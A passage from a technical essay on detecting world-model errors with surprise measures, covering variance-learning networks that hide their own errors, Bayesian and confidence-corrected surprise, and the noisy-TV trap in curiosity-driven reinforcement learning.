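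They found the same problem in a world model that predicts how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The network ignored a fraction of the examples by assigning them high uncertainty. These were the most important examples because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. A monitor built on this network would be least sensitive where a robot most needs an accurate model.

Their remedy multiplies the loss on each example by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some weight to the badly predicted examples. With the best setting, the typical test error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding task, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. However, a network that predicted a Student-t distribution had lower average surprise on the sliding task than the repaired Gaussian network, although its typical error was more than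 twice as large. An engineer who chose between them by average surprise would pick the one that predicts less accurately where the object goes.

### What the fixes repair

Researchers disagree about how common this training failure is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) mostly did not see it in their experiments on molecules, photographs and tables of data. They suspect other researchers stopped training when the surprise on validation data was lowest, before the predicted mean had finished improving. That may explain some of the reported failures, but it is unlikely to explain the sine curve example, where the model's fit was still wrong after ten million updates.

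Jordahn and colleagues saw the opposite failure. A large network can memorise its training examples, including their noise. The training errors then shrink towards zero, and so does the predicted variance, which would cause false alarms on new data. To prevent this, they train the mean first and then fit the variance on examples kept out of training. For one molecular property, 200 such examples were enough to give better predictive distributions than networks that learned the mean and variance together.

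According to Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, the two failures are extremes of the same ambiguity, since a very flexible model can attribute the data to signal or to noise. Penalising complexity in the mean can push nearly all the structure into the variance, while an unpenalised mean can fit every point. The change between these extremes can be abrupt, and repeated runs with the same settings can differ substantially. They prove that the loss has no minimum when only the mean or only the variance is penalised, so both need a penalty. Only a comparatively narrow range of settings works.

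Other fixes are also meant to stop the variance from interfering with the mean. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) optimises the variance only for a given mean. *UDF-GMA* (2025), a system for assessing movements, penalises large variances because the network may otherwise take a "shortcut" and ignore the data. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a useful test of whether the mean predictions are at least as good as those of an equally powerful network trained on the mean alone.

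None of this would help with the hidden switch. A memoryless model trained on the mean alone would also predict zero, so the robot's model passes that test. Fitting the spread on new readings would give 3 again, because the new readings alternate too. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which also trains the mean first, assumes that the estimated mean is unbiased or converges to the truth. The remaining error measures the noise only if that assumption holds. Better training can find the best model in a class, but if no model in the class can represent the switch, the estimated variance will still include the switch's effect.

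Comparing several networks may not expose the error either. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The usual method measures ignorance by how much the networks disagree. In one region, the data had almost no noise, but the true curve was hard to learn. The networks got it wrong in similar ways, so the ensemble's estimates were high for noise and low for ignorance.

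A model that mistakes its own errors for noise can still be useful to a planner. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) designed an agent that learns from a fixed set of past data and subtracts a penalty from its expected reward wherever its model predicts a large variance. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared this variance with the model's actual errors on two simulated robots and found rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.71 on data gathered by other policies. They treat the simulators as deterministic, so the variance that the networks had learned as noise roughly indicated where their own errors were large.

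The variance penalty keeps a cautious agent away from places where its model is bad. But the same variance keeps a monitor silent there, because entropy-centred surprise subtracts the most where the predicted spread is widest. The designer could set an alarm on the predicted spread itself, but it would also go off on gravel, where a wide spread is correct.

### Misses caused by raising the threshold

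Raising the threshold on raw surprise to stop false alarms on gravel also causes misses on the quiet floor, as the single-step figures showed. Averaging over 100 steps doesn't fix this. If the engineer limits false alarms on gravel to 2.3% of windows, the model on the quiet floor must be off by 2.2 centimetres at every step before the average surprise reaches the threshold. With centred surprise, an error of 0.53 centimetres is enough.

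A separate threshold for each place avoids this. But a threshold set from the scores of a model that is already wrong will be loose enough to allow for its errors, much as a fitted spread is. Engineers should therefore look for patterns in the signs and order of the errors before raising a threshold.

The table gives average scores in nats and the resulting verdicts for 100-step windows. The thresholds are 3.5 for raw surprise and 0.14 for centred surprise.

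| Region | Model | Raw surprise | Centred surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet floor | Correct | 1.42, correctly silent | 0, correctly silent |
| Noisy floor | Correct | 3.72, false alarm | 0, correctly silent |
| Quiet floor | Wrong by 1 cm (one spread) | 1.92, miss | 0.50, correct alarm |
| Noisy floor | Wrong by 10 cm (one spread) | 4.22, alarm, but a correct model would also trigger it | 0.50, correct alarm |
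| Noisy floor | Wrong by 1 cm | 3.73, alarm, but a correct model would also trigger it | 0.005, miss if a centimetre matters |
| Hidden switch, no noise | Wrong, with the error recorded as noise | 2.52, miss | 0, miss |
| Coin that always lands heads | Wrong, assumes a fair coin | 0.69, miss | 0, miss |

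## Does measuring changes of belief, as Bayesian surprise does, solve the problem?

Bayesian surprise prevents many false alarms, but it can miss errors that entropy-centred surprise detects. Once the agent has learned how random its world is, further random outcomes hardly change its beliefs about which model is right, so the score shrinks. The score also shrinks when the agent becomes confident in a wrong model, even if that model keeps predicting badly.

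### The case for measuring belief change

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, argue that an observation is surprising only if it changes the observer's beliefs, however improbable it was. The standard illustration is television snow, the random flicker on an untuned set. If each pixel on a 640 by 480 screen is black or white with equal probability, every frame has the same Shannon surprise, about 213,000 nats. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells the example with a viewer who expects CNN or the BBC and is highly surprised when snow appears. But once the viewer believes that the screen is showing snow, another random frame gives no reason to change that belief.

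Itti and Baldi average over the beliefs held after the observation, so their score is KL(w′‖w) instead of KL(w‖w′). If the viewer gave snow a probability of 1%, the first frame scores ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and later frames score almost nothing. This version also gives an exact split of Shannon surprise, which *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* states for beliefs about hidden states but which holds for beliefs about models too:

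S = KL(w′‖w) + U

Here U is the average Shannon surprise of the observation under the candidate models, weighted by the agent's updated beliefs. It is the surprise that remains after the agent has learned from the observation. U includes noise, so a monitor that uses only Bayesian surprise can ignore noise. But U also includes errors that all the candidates share, so the monitor can miss those errors too.

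This matters for Itti and Baldi's argument against outlier detectors, which flag any observation that is improbable under the current best model. They consider an observation that is very improbable under both of two candidate models, and call it a false positive because it doesn't help to decide between them. If each model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, its Shannon surprise is 6.91 nats and its Bayesian surprise is zero. Calling it a false positive is reasonable if one of the models is right. But if the observation occurs 50 times in 1,000 steps, when both models predict about one, both are almost certainly wrong, and Bayesian surprise is still zero every time.

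The two measures diverge on some trials of the experiment in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*. On each trial, participants saw a shape and heard a tone, each of which could be a good or a bad sign. At any time, only the shapes or only the tones predicted whether participants would win or lose money, with 90% accuracy, and which of the two was predictive switched five or six times in 60 trials. Suppose a participant is 90% sure that the shapes are currently predictive.

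- If both signs are good, a loss has a probability of 10% whichever of them matters. Its Shannon surprise is 2.30 nats, but it changes no belief, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.
- If the shape is good and the tone is bad, a loss has a probability of 18% and a lower Shannon surprise, 1.71 nats. But the participant's confidence in the shapes should fall from 90% to 50%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.37 nats.

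### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested their measure by recording eye movements. Eight people watched clips from a set of 50, which totalled over 25 minutes and showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television programmes. Each clip had four viewers, and the analysis covered 10,192 saccades (quick jumps of the gaze). A computer model calculated Bayesian surprise for every patch of the picture, using 72 detectors of simple features such as colour, orientation and motion. Itti and Baldi then compared the scores where people looked with the scores at random places.

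Over 72% of saccades went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84% for saccades on which all four viewers agreed. Bayesian surprise separated the places people looked at from random ones nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures, which detected outliers, and 60% better than the entropy of the picture patch. A later paper, *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010), gives Bayesian surprise a score of 0.7 for predicting gaze. Chance scores 0.5, a simple contrast measure 0.6 and the gaze of other people 0.8.

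The study is good evidence that changes in simple visual features attract the eye. A light that keeps blinking, for example, remains an outlier against a still background but is surprising only for a moment. However, the entropy in this comparison measures the variety of pixel values within one patch, not the Shannon surprise of a model that predicts the next frame. The study also didn't test whether people notice that their understanding of a scene is wrong. A needless glance does almost no harm, but a robot that stops needlessly may fail at its task.

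People may well respond to both Bayesian surprise and Shannon surprise. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* cites earlier work that linked Bayesian surprise to a brain response called the P3a, and Shannon surprise to another called the P3b. In its own data, a single surprise score correlated with brain activity in the time windows of both responses, so the two kinds of surprise may not separate cleanly.

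### How the score fades under noise

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin whose bias it doesn't know, and at first considers every bias equally likely. After n tosses, the variance of its belief about the probability of heads is about 1/(4n). The next toss shifts the belief only slightly, and the expected Bayesian surprise is about

1/(2n) nats

The Bayesian surprise of a fair coin toss is 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000, while the Shannon surprise stays near 0.69 nats per toss. Baldi and Itti give the same general result, that Bayesian surprise falls as the inverse of the number of training examples. An alarm with a threshold of 0.01 nats would therefore stop going off after about 50 tosses, even though the coin is as unpredictable as before.

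Rare events take longer to stop being surprising, because the Bayesian surprise of an event falls as the agent sees that particular event more often. Suppose a sensor glitch occurs once in a thousand readings, and the robot starts with the same open-minded belief about its frequency. The first glitch has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.58 nats, almost regardless of how many normal readings came before it. After a hundred glitches, the next one has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.005 nats, although its Shannon surprise is still close to 6.91 nats. So a monitor based on Bayesian surprise may react to the first few glitches, which seems reasonable, but it will not keep reacting to them.

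### When every candidate is wrong

Now suppose the agent considers only two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance, and gives them even odds. The real coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are about a trillion to one (4²⁰). The next toss hardly changes the agent's belief, so Bayesian surprise is practically zero.

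The predictions are still bad. An agent that is certain of the 80% coin expects an average Shannon surprise of 0.50 nats per toss, but it gets 0.78. Of the 0.28 nats of excess, 0.10 is the KL divergence, and the other 0.17 arises because the real coin is noisier than the modeled one. The error also matters for decisions. If a ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads costs 70 cents, the agent expects to gain 10 cents per ticket but loses 10 cents on average.

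Entropy-centred surprise would detect this. If the model were right, the average excess over 100 tosses would have a standard deviation of 0.055 nats, so an excess of 0.28 nats is five standard deviations from zero. Counting the tails gives the same evidence, because the model predicts 20 and the coin produces 40.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, belief is eventually confined to a particular set of parameter values, even if every model is wrong. According to Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, these values fit the data best, meaning they have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models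 with infinitely many parameters. In the coin example, the divergence is 0.10 nats for the 80% coin and 0.38 nats for the 20% coin, so belief settles on the 80% coin. The theorem guarantees only the best fit among the candidates, which may still be poor.

If the real coin is fair, the two candidates fit equally well, and the agent's belief never settles. The odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which wanders up and down at random. After 10,000 tosses, the agent has a 96% chance of being more than 99.9% sure of one of the two coins, and it is equally likely to favor either one. But the difference always returns to zero eventually, leaving the agent undecided again. This happens about 80 times in the first 10,000 tosses and about 800 times in the first million. Each time, the next toss has a Bayesian surprise of 0.22 nats. In between, Bayesian surprise is often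 close to zero, although the model's predictions are just as bad. Berk also gives an example in which belief fails to converge.

An agent whose beliefs wander can still make good predictions. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses an agent that thinks a fair coin is biased but doesn't know in which direction or by how much. However many times the coin is tossed, the agent's probability that the bias is towards heads can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 90%. But the agent's candidate models include coins arbitrarily close to fair, so its estimate of the bias converges to the truth and its predictions become correct. Only its belief about the direction of the bias remains arbitrary. Autzen regards this as a flaw in the Bayesian approach and recommends that agents look at more than the probabilities of their models.

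Beliefs can also settle on one explanation when the data fit another equally well. Jin describes a worker whose stalled career could be explained equally well by a lack of ability or by ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. The second explanation requires two quantities to take exact values, while the first requires only one, so there are many more nearly fitting versions of the first. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule makes the worker nearly certain of having no ability, even if the other explanation is true. Bayesian surprise would then be low, but the worker might wrongly turn down a job with a better manager, believing that circumstances make no difference.

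One possible fix is to divide Bayesian surprise by the value that the agent expects. Suppose a robot estimates the average of a sensor's readings and assumes that their standard deviation is 1, when it is really 2. After n readings, the Bayesian surprise of the next one is about z²/(2n), where z is the reading's distance from the estimate, measured in assumed standard deviations. The expected value is 1/(2n), so the ratio is about z². It averages 4 instead of 1, which reveals the error. But engineers already use z² to check Kalman filters, and they can compute it without measuring changes of belief. It also still misses errors that the robot has already counted as noise.

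### Beliefs about parameters and beliefs about the present state

The coin examples concern beliefs about parameters, which are fixed features of the world such as a coin's bias. Agents also have beliefs about the current state, such as where a robot is standing. Papers use "Bayesian surprise" for changes in either kind of belief, but the two kinds behave differently under noise. Because a parameter stays the same, the agent can learn it and stop being surprised. If parts of the state change at random at every step, however, each observation gives the agent new information about them, no matter how well it knows the parameters.

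For example, suppose a lamp shows one of eight colours at random at each step, and the agent knows that all eight are equally likely. Before looking, it gives each colour a probability of 1/8. Afterwards, it is certain which colour is showing. The change in its belief about the state is

KL(w′‖w) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats

at every step, forever. Its belief about how the lamp works doesn't change at all, so the parameter surprise is zero. Since the observation reveals the state completely, U is also zero here, and the state surprise equals the Shannon surprise. The advantage of measuring belief change has disappeared.

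A belief about the state settles if the state persists, so television snow stops being surprising when the belief is about whether the screen is showing snow. If the belief were about the brightness of each pixel, every frame would be as surprising as the last.

Learned world models usually compute state surprise. They predict a compressed description of the next observation, revise it once the observation arrives, and measure the KL divergence between the predicted and revised descriptions. Some monitors use this divergence as their alarm signal, but randomness in the state keeps it high even when the model is correct.

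State surprise also depends on where the model places the noise. Suppose a robot on gravel measures how far it drifts at each step, and its readings vary with a spread of about 10 centimetres. One model attributes this to the drift, with a spread of 10, and gives the sensor an error of 1. Another attributes it to the sensor, with an error of 10, and gives the drift a spread of 1. Assume that successive drifts and sensor errors are independent. Both models then predict exactly the same readings, so their Shannon surprise is always the same. But for Gaussian noise, the average state surprise is

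½ ln(1 + τ²/r²)

where τ is the spread of the drift and r the spread of the sensor error. This gives 2.31 nats per step for the first model and 0.005 for the second. A designer who saw only the second number might think that the robot was on a smooth floor.

### Correcting for confidence

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2018), in *Balancing New against Old Information*, object to both Shannon and Bayesian surprise. They distinguish the puzzlement people feel when something doesn't fit from the enlightenment that follows once they revise their view. Bayesian surprise measures the enlightenment, so it is known only after the update, and it is hard to see how it could determine the size of that update. Shannon surprise is available sooner, but it doesn't depend on how firmly someone held the belief that the observation contradicts.

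Their alternative is confidence-corrected surprise. It compares the agent's current beliefs with those of a newcomer who starts with equal odds on every model and has seen only the latest observation:

C = KL(w‖f) = Σ w(ν) ln [w(ν)/f(ν)]

where f(ν) is the newcomer's probability for model ν. The agent can compute this without updating its own beliefs. Faraji and colleagues show that C is the sum of the Shannon surprise, the Bayesian surprise KL(w‖w′), the agent's commitment (the negative entropy of its beliefs) and a term that depends only on the observation. The comparison with a fresh start resembles the one in Bayes factor surprise, which compares the probabilities of the observation instead.

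Faraji and colleagues' main example is a company choosing a chief executive from four candidates. Colleague A has a 75% belief in the model that favours the first candidate and 25% in the model that favours the second. Colleague C has no opinion and gives each of the four models 25%. If the second candidate wins, both had given that outcome a probability of 25%, so their Shannon surprise is 1.39 nats. If each model gives its favourite a 99% chance, confidence-corrected surprise is 3.72 nats for A and 2.89 for C, which fits the intuition that someone with a firm opinion should be more puzzled. Bayesian surprise is 2.89 nats for both, although Faraji and colleagues suggest it would be higher for A once both had updated their beliefs. The whole difference in confidence-corrected surprise therefore comes from A's greater commitment.

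The commitment term causes problems for a monitor. The table gives the scores of the next toss for the agent learning the bias of a fair coin, assuming it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails and updates by Bayes' rule.

| Tosses so far | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.043 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 1.60 |
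| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 3.88 |

Confidence-corrected surprise keeps rising as the agent learns, by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in the number of tosses. The agent becomes more certain of the correct bias, while the newcomer who has seen one toss stays nearly ignorant, so their beliefs grow further apart. An alarm with any fixed threshold would eventually go off at every toss, even though the model is right.

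The score doesn't rise in this way when the 20% and 80% coins are the only candidates. Once the agent is certain of the 80% coin, its confidence-corrected surprise equals its Shannon surprise, which is 0.22 nats for heads and 1.61 for tails. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the score averages 0.78 nats and doesn't fade as Bayesian surprise does. But it would average 0.50 nats even if the model were right, so the monitor would again have to subtract the entropy.

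In *VASE*, Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) adapt the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their score averages the Shannon surprise of the observation over the candidate models, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, and subtracts a multiple of the entropy of those beliefs. They prove that the average equals Shannon surprise plus Bayesian surprise, so the agent can include the change in belief without computing the update, which saves time when the model is a large neural network. For a monitor, however, the Shannon term is a drawback because it makes the score respond to random noise again.

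Faraji and colleagues designed their measure to control learning, and it works better for that purpose. In their learning rule, a more surprising observation gets more weight relative to what the agent already believes, so the agent never becomes completely certain. They tested the rule in a simulated maze of 16 rooms that switched between two layouts without warning, on average every 200 steps. The agent moved through the doors at random and assumed there was only one layout. Its surprise jumped after each switch, and 100 steps later its estimates already resembled the new layout.

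An agent that used ordinary Bayesian updating became steadily more certain and learned an average of the two layouts. For instance, room 6 led to rooms 2, 5, 7 and 10 in one layout and to rooms 1, 3, 10 and 13 in the other. The averaged model gives room 10 a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six 1/8. Its Shannon surprise averages 1.91 nats in either layout, which equals its entropy, so entropy-centred surprise averages zero. Someone who knew the current layout would average 1.39 nats. Neither Bayesian surprise nor entropy-centred surprise would reveal the error to the averaging agent. Confidence-corrected surprise wouldn't jump at a switch either, because a switch doesn't make the agent's observations any less probable on average. The first agent noticed the switches because its learning rule kept it from averaging the two layouts.

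This readiness to relearn is a drawback when the world is stable, because the agent overreacts to chance events. In a simpler task, the agent had to estimate the average of noisy numbers while that average occasionally jumped. The rule did about as well as an approximate Bayesian method that used information about how often jumps occurred, but it did significantly worse when jumps were rarest, about once in 100 steps.

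## What is the noisy-TV problem, and what do experiments show?

The noisy-TV problem affects agents that earn reward for surprise. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame and so keeps earning reward. A coin that the agent can toss repeatedly has the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also calls the problem a "stochastic trap". Many curious agents are rewarded according to the same score that a likelihood monitor uses to raise alarms, so experiments on them are also informative about monitors.

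### A reward for prediction errors

Many tasks reward an agent so rarely that it almost never succeeds by trying actions at random. One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for reaching situations its world model predicts badly. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version of this idea to 1990.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewards an agent whenever its world model's expectations differ from reality, so the agent learns to bring about situations where the model fails. The model is then supposed to learn from those situations. As its errors shrink, so does the reward, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on to something it can't yet predict.

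The same paper points out that this fails in a random environment. The model keeps making errors there, so the agent keeps earning reward, although there is no reason to expect the model to improve. Schmidhuber therefore proposed rewarding improvements in the predictions instead of the errors themselves.

### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with Shannon surprise as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. They measured surprise as the squared error of a neural network that predicted features of the next image. Apart from constants, this is the Shannon surprise under a Gaussian prediction with a fixed spread. The network therefore couldn't reduce its surprise by predicting a wider spread, unlike the networks that learned to treat their errors as noise.

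Depending on the features, the curious agents scored more points than a random agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, even though they were never rewarded for points. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so earns the agent more reward. Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in any of the games, so they built an environment to test for it.

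The experiment used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also earned the surprise reward typically learned to reach it every time.

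Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, though agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. These agents also earned a point for reaching the goal, so an agent that stumbled on it had a reason to leave the television. An agent driven by curiosity alone would not have that reason. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

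### Why the agent stays

Suppose a television shows one of eight channels at random at every step. Like the lamp with eight colours, it gives an agent with a perfect model a surprise of 2.08 nats at every step, and further learning cannot reduce this reward.

A new corridor might give a reward of 5 nats on the first step and 10% less on each further step, as the agent learns to predict it. Its total reward can't exceed 50 nats, however long the agent stays. The television gives more than that in 25 steps. From the tenth step in the corridor, the television also gives more reward per step, so the agent gets more by going back to it.

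The agent may not visit the corridor at all. If the corridor is ten steps away across familiar ground, the round trip takes 20 steps without reward, and the television would have yielded 41.6 nats in that time. The first nine steps in the corridor yield only 11.9 nats more than the television would have in the same time. Even an agent that does not discount future reward would therefore stay where it is.

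The result changes if each corridor leads straight into another new one. Nine steps in a new corridor yield 30.6 nats, compared with 18.7 for nine steps of watching television, so the agent should keep exploring as long as new ground is close by. A television attracts an agent most strongly once the agent can predict everything else nearby. This may partly explain why the television in the maze slowed the agents down without always stopping them.

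*Artificial Neural Networks (Gerstner). Solutions for week 13* derives the same limit for the state prediction error. After unlimited practice, the error for an outcome with true probability p is still 1 − p, or 0.875 for each of the eight channels. But the change in the agent's estimated probabilities falls to zero, as Bayesian surprise does.

### Noise that the agent can switch on

Noise attracts a curious agent only when the agent's actions affect how much of it the agent sees. If static covered part of the agent's view wherever it went, every action would earn the same extra reward, so the noise would give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, though it could still slow learning. If the noise is in one place, the agent has a reason to go there and stay. Noise that the agent can switch on itself is harder to escape, because the agent may be able to get the reward anywhere.

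Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested both kinds of noise in a maze with three rooms. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In the other, the agent saw a random photograph instead of the maze whenever it chose to do nothing. The existing exploration methods visited fewer places in both versions than in the maze without noise, and the drop was largest when the agent could trigger the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) used a similar trigger in a simpler grid of rooms, where one action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, although without the noise it had explored better than an agent with no such reward.

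Some curious agents are designed to ignore noise by predicting only features that they can control. They learn these features by using the observations before and after each step to infer which action they took. This should filter out leaves moving in the wind, because the leaves contain no information about the action. But if an action changes the television channel, the channel change shows that the agent took that action, so the features are likely to include the change. Burda and colleagues used such features in one version of the television experiment, and the television slowed those agents too.

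Hou and colleagues found a particularly large effect on an agent of this kind in a simulated car task. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. The agent visited 91% of the bins without noise, but only 13% when it could replace its observations with random numbers. For an agent rewarded for improving its predictions, coverage fell only from 77% to 67%. However, the action that produced the noise also froze the car, so choosing it for any reason left fewer steps for exploring. Part of the drop in coverage may therefore come from the freezing rather than from any attraction to noise.

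### An agent in a noisy room

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a reward meant to avoid the problem. A fixed network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The reward is the prediction error, which measures novelty because it is usually low for observations that resemble earlier ones. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second network never has to predict anything random.

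Noise can still attract an agent with this reward, because it keeps producing observations that the agent hasn't seen before. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested this in a maze with four rooms. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They added a coordinate to the agent's observations that took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom left room and was always zero elsewhere. The agent could enter or leave the room but could not influence the noise.

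The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-conditioned agent, which receives no reward for novelty and instead moves towards states that are similar to the goal in its learned representation. The novelty-seeking agent continued to spend longer there even after it had found the goal.

| | Novelty-seeking agent | Goal-conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|
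| Share of cells visited, no noise | 82% | 90% |
| Share of cells visited, noisy room | 91% | 36% |
| Success rate, no noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 11% | about 8% |

The shares of cells visited can mislead because the noise raises the number of cells from 121 to 371. Each value of the extra coordinate counts as a different place, so two thirds of the cells exist only because of the noise, and an agent can visit them just by waiting in the room. The success rates show that the distraction slowed the novelty-seeking agent a lot but made it only slightly less likely to reach the goal. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

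### People in a random region

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also get distracted. Participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of three disks below it to reach another image. The environment had 61 images, including three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew about the three values and had to find a goal five times.

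A path of six images led to the goals, and wrong turns led to two trap images. At the fourth image, one disk led to an image picked at random from 50 others, none of which had a reward. Each of the 50 had one disk that led back to the path and two that led to another random image.

In practice, every participant could reach only one of the three goals, because the other two had a probability of about one in 100 million. This goal was worth 2 francs for some participants and 3 or 4 for others. The 2-franc group therefore had good reason to keep searching after finding it, while the 4-franc group had already found the best one.

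The analysis included 57 of the 63 participants. During the first search, the share of time they spent in the random region rose from the first half to the second. In the later searches, the 2-franc group spent the most time there, and their searches showed no sign of getting shorter. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the region, even though they had nothing to gain. They probably weren't lost, because 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal.

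Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four computer models of the participants' choices. All four learned from the money, and three also added a reward, one for novelty, one for Shannon surprise and one for information gain. An image's novelty was the negative logarithm of the fraction of steps so far on which the participant had seen it, regardless of the image before it. For example, after 200 steps, an image seen once has a novelty of about 5.3 nats, and an image seen 40 times has a novelty of about 1.6. Once a participant has learned how the random region works, every random jump has a Shannon surprise of ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, whether the image is new or familiar.

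The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty best explained the choices of most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty model also matched the data most closely across 43 summary statistics. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first search and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

The study is good evidence that people can keep exploring a random region, but it doesn't show that they mistake noise for a gap in their knowledge. People who simply like new images would behave in much the same way. The 2-franc group also knew that better goals existed, so some further searching was sensible, although Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that the group searched the random region too much. Participants didn't choose their first visit freely, because the first disk they clicked at the fourth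 image always led to the random region. The models that included one of the three extra rewards had 27 adjustable parameters, so the researchers treat the models as summaries of behaviour, not established accounts of how people think. They also point out that the task is more like switching channels than watching static, so it doesn't contradict the common view that people soon tire of a flickering screen.

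### How curious agents compare with monitors

A curious agent can treat a high value of −ln P(o | h, a) as a sign that it has something to learn, and a predictive-likelihood alarm can use the same value to flag the model as wrong. Both inferences fail when the observation is random and the model already describes the randomness correctly.

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. They note that only the first, too little data, makes the error useful for exploration. A monitor should also respond to some of the others.

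| Cause of the error | Should a curious agent stay? | Should a monitor raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Yes | Yes, if the error affects the plan |
| Randomness in the world | No | No |
| Missing information or a model class that is too simple | No, more data won't help | Yes, if the error affects the plan |
| Training that failed to find the best available model | Only if more training would help | Yes, if the error affects the plan |

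A curious agent seeks out noise, while a monitor meets only the noise on the robot's route, so the analogy between them fails on this point. When the model is correct, the alarm with a threshold of 3.5 nats goes off on 46% of steps on gravel and 2.3% of steps on the quiet floor. On a delivery route of 1,000 steps, 50 of them on gravel, the monitor would raise about 45 false alarms. A curious robot would settle on the gravel, where its average surprise is higher, and the same monitor would raise about 460 false alarms in 1,000 steps there. Judging by the dramatic failures of curious agents would therefore overestimate how often a monitor will be wrong on an ordinary route.

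They can also understate it. If the whole building had a gravel floor, a curious robot would have no reason to prefer one room over another, because it compares surprise between places. The monitor would still go off on 46% of steps, because it compares surprise with a fixed threshold.

The robot's response to an alarm also matters. If it turns back, it will avoid the gravel even when the gravel is the best route. If it stops to collect readings until its surprise falls, it will stay on the gravel indefinitely, like the agent in front of the television. A robot that uses surprise to decide where to gather data is a curious agent, even if it earns no reward for surprise.

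A remedy that works for curious agents may also be unsuitable for a monitor. Burda and colleagues explain that rewards for improvement are meant to avoid errors caused by randomness or misspecification. In the hidden-switch example, the robot with no memory will never predict its drift better, however many readings it collects. A reward for improvement would correctly lead a curious agent to move on, but a monitor that used the same score would miss the error.

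## Can the noise be estimated and subtracted from the surprise?

Several methods estimate noise and subtract it well enough to keep curious agents away from noisy TVs. But they estimate noise from the errors that remain after training, and some of those errors may arise because the model is too simple. Subtracting them does a curious agent little harm, but it can make a monitor miss failures it should detect.

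Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes around their true average. Bias is the gap between that average and the model's typical prediction, and variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model learned from. More data reduces only the variance, so a curious agent should look for places where the variance is high, but it observes only the total of all three.

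In the hidden-switch example, the robot alternately drifts 3 centimetres right and left, and its model always predicts zero. The noise is zero, the variance is close to zero after enough data, and bias² is 9. A monitor should respond to this bias, even though a curious agent can ignore it.

### Subtracting a predicted variance

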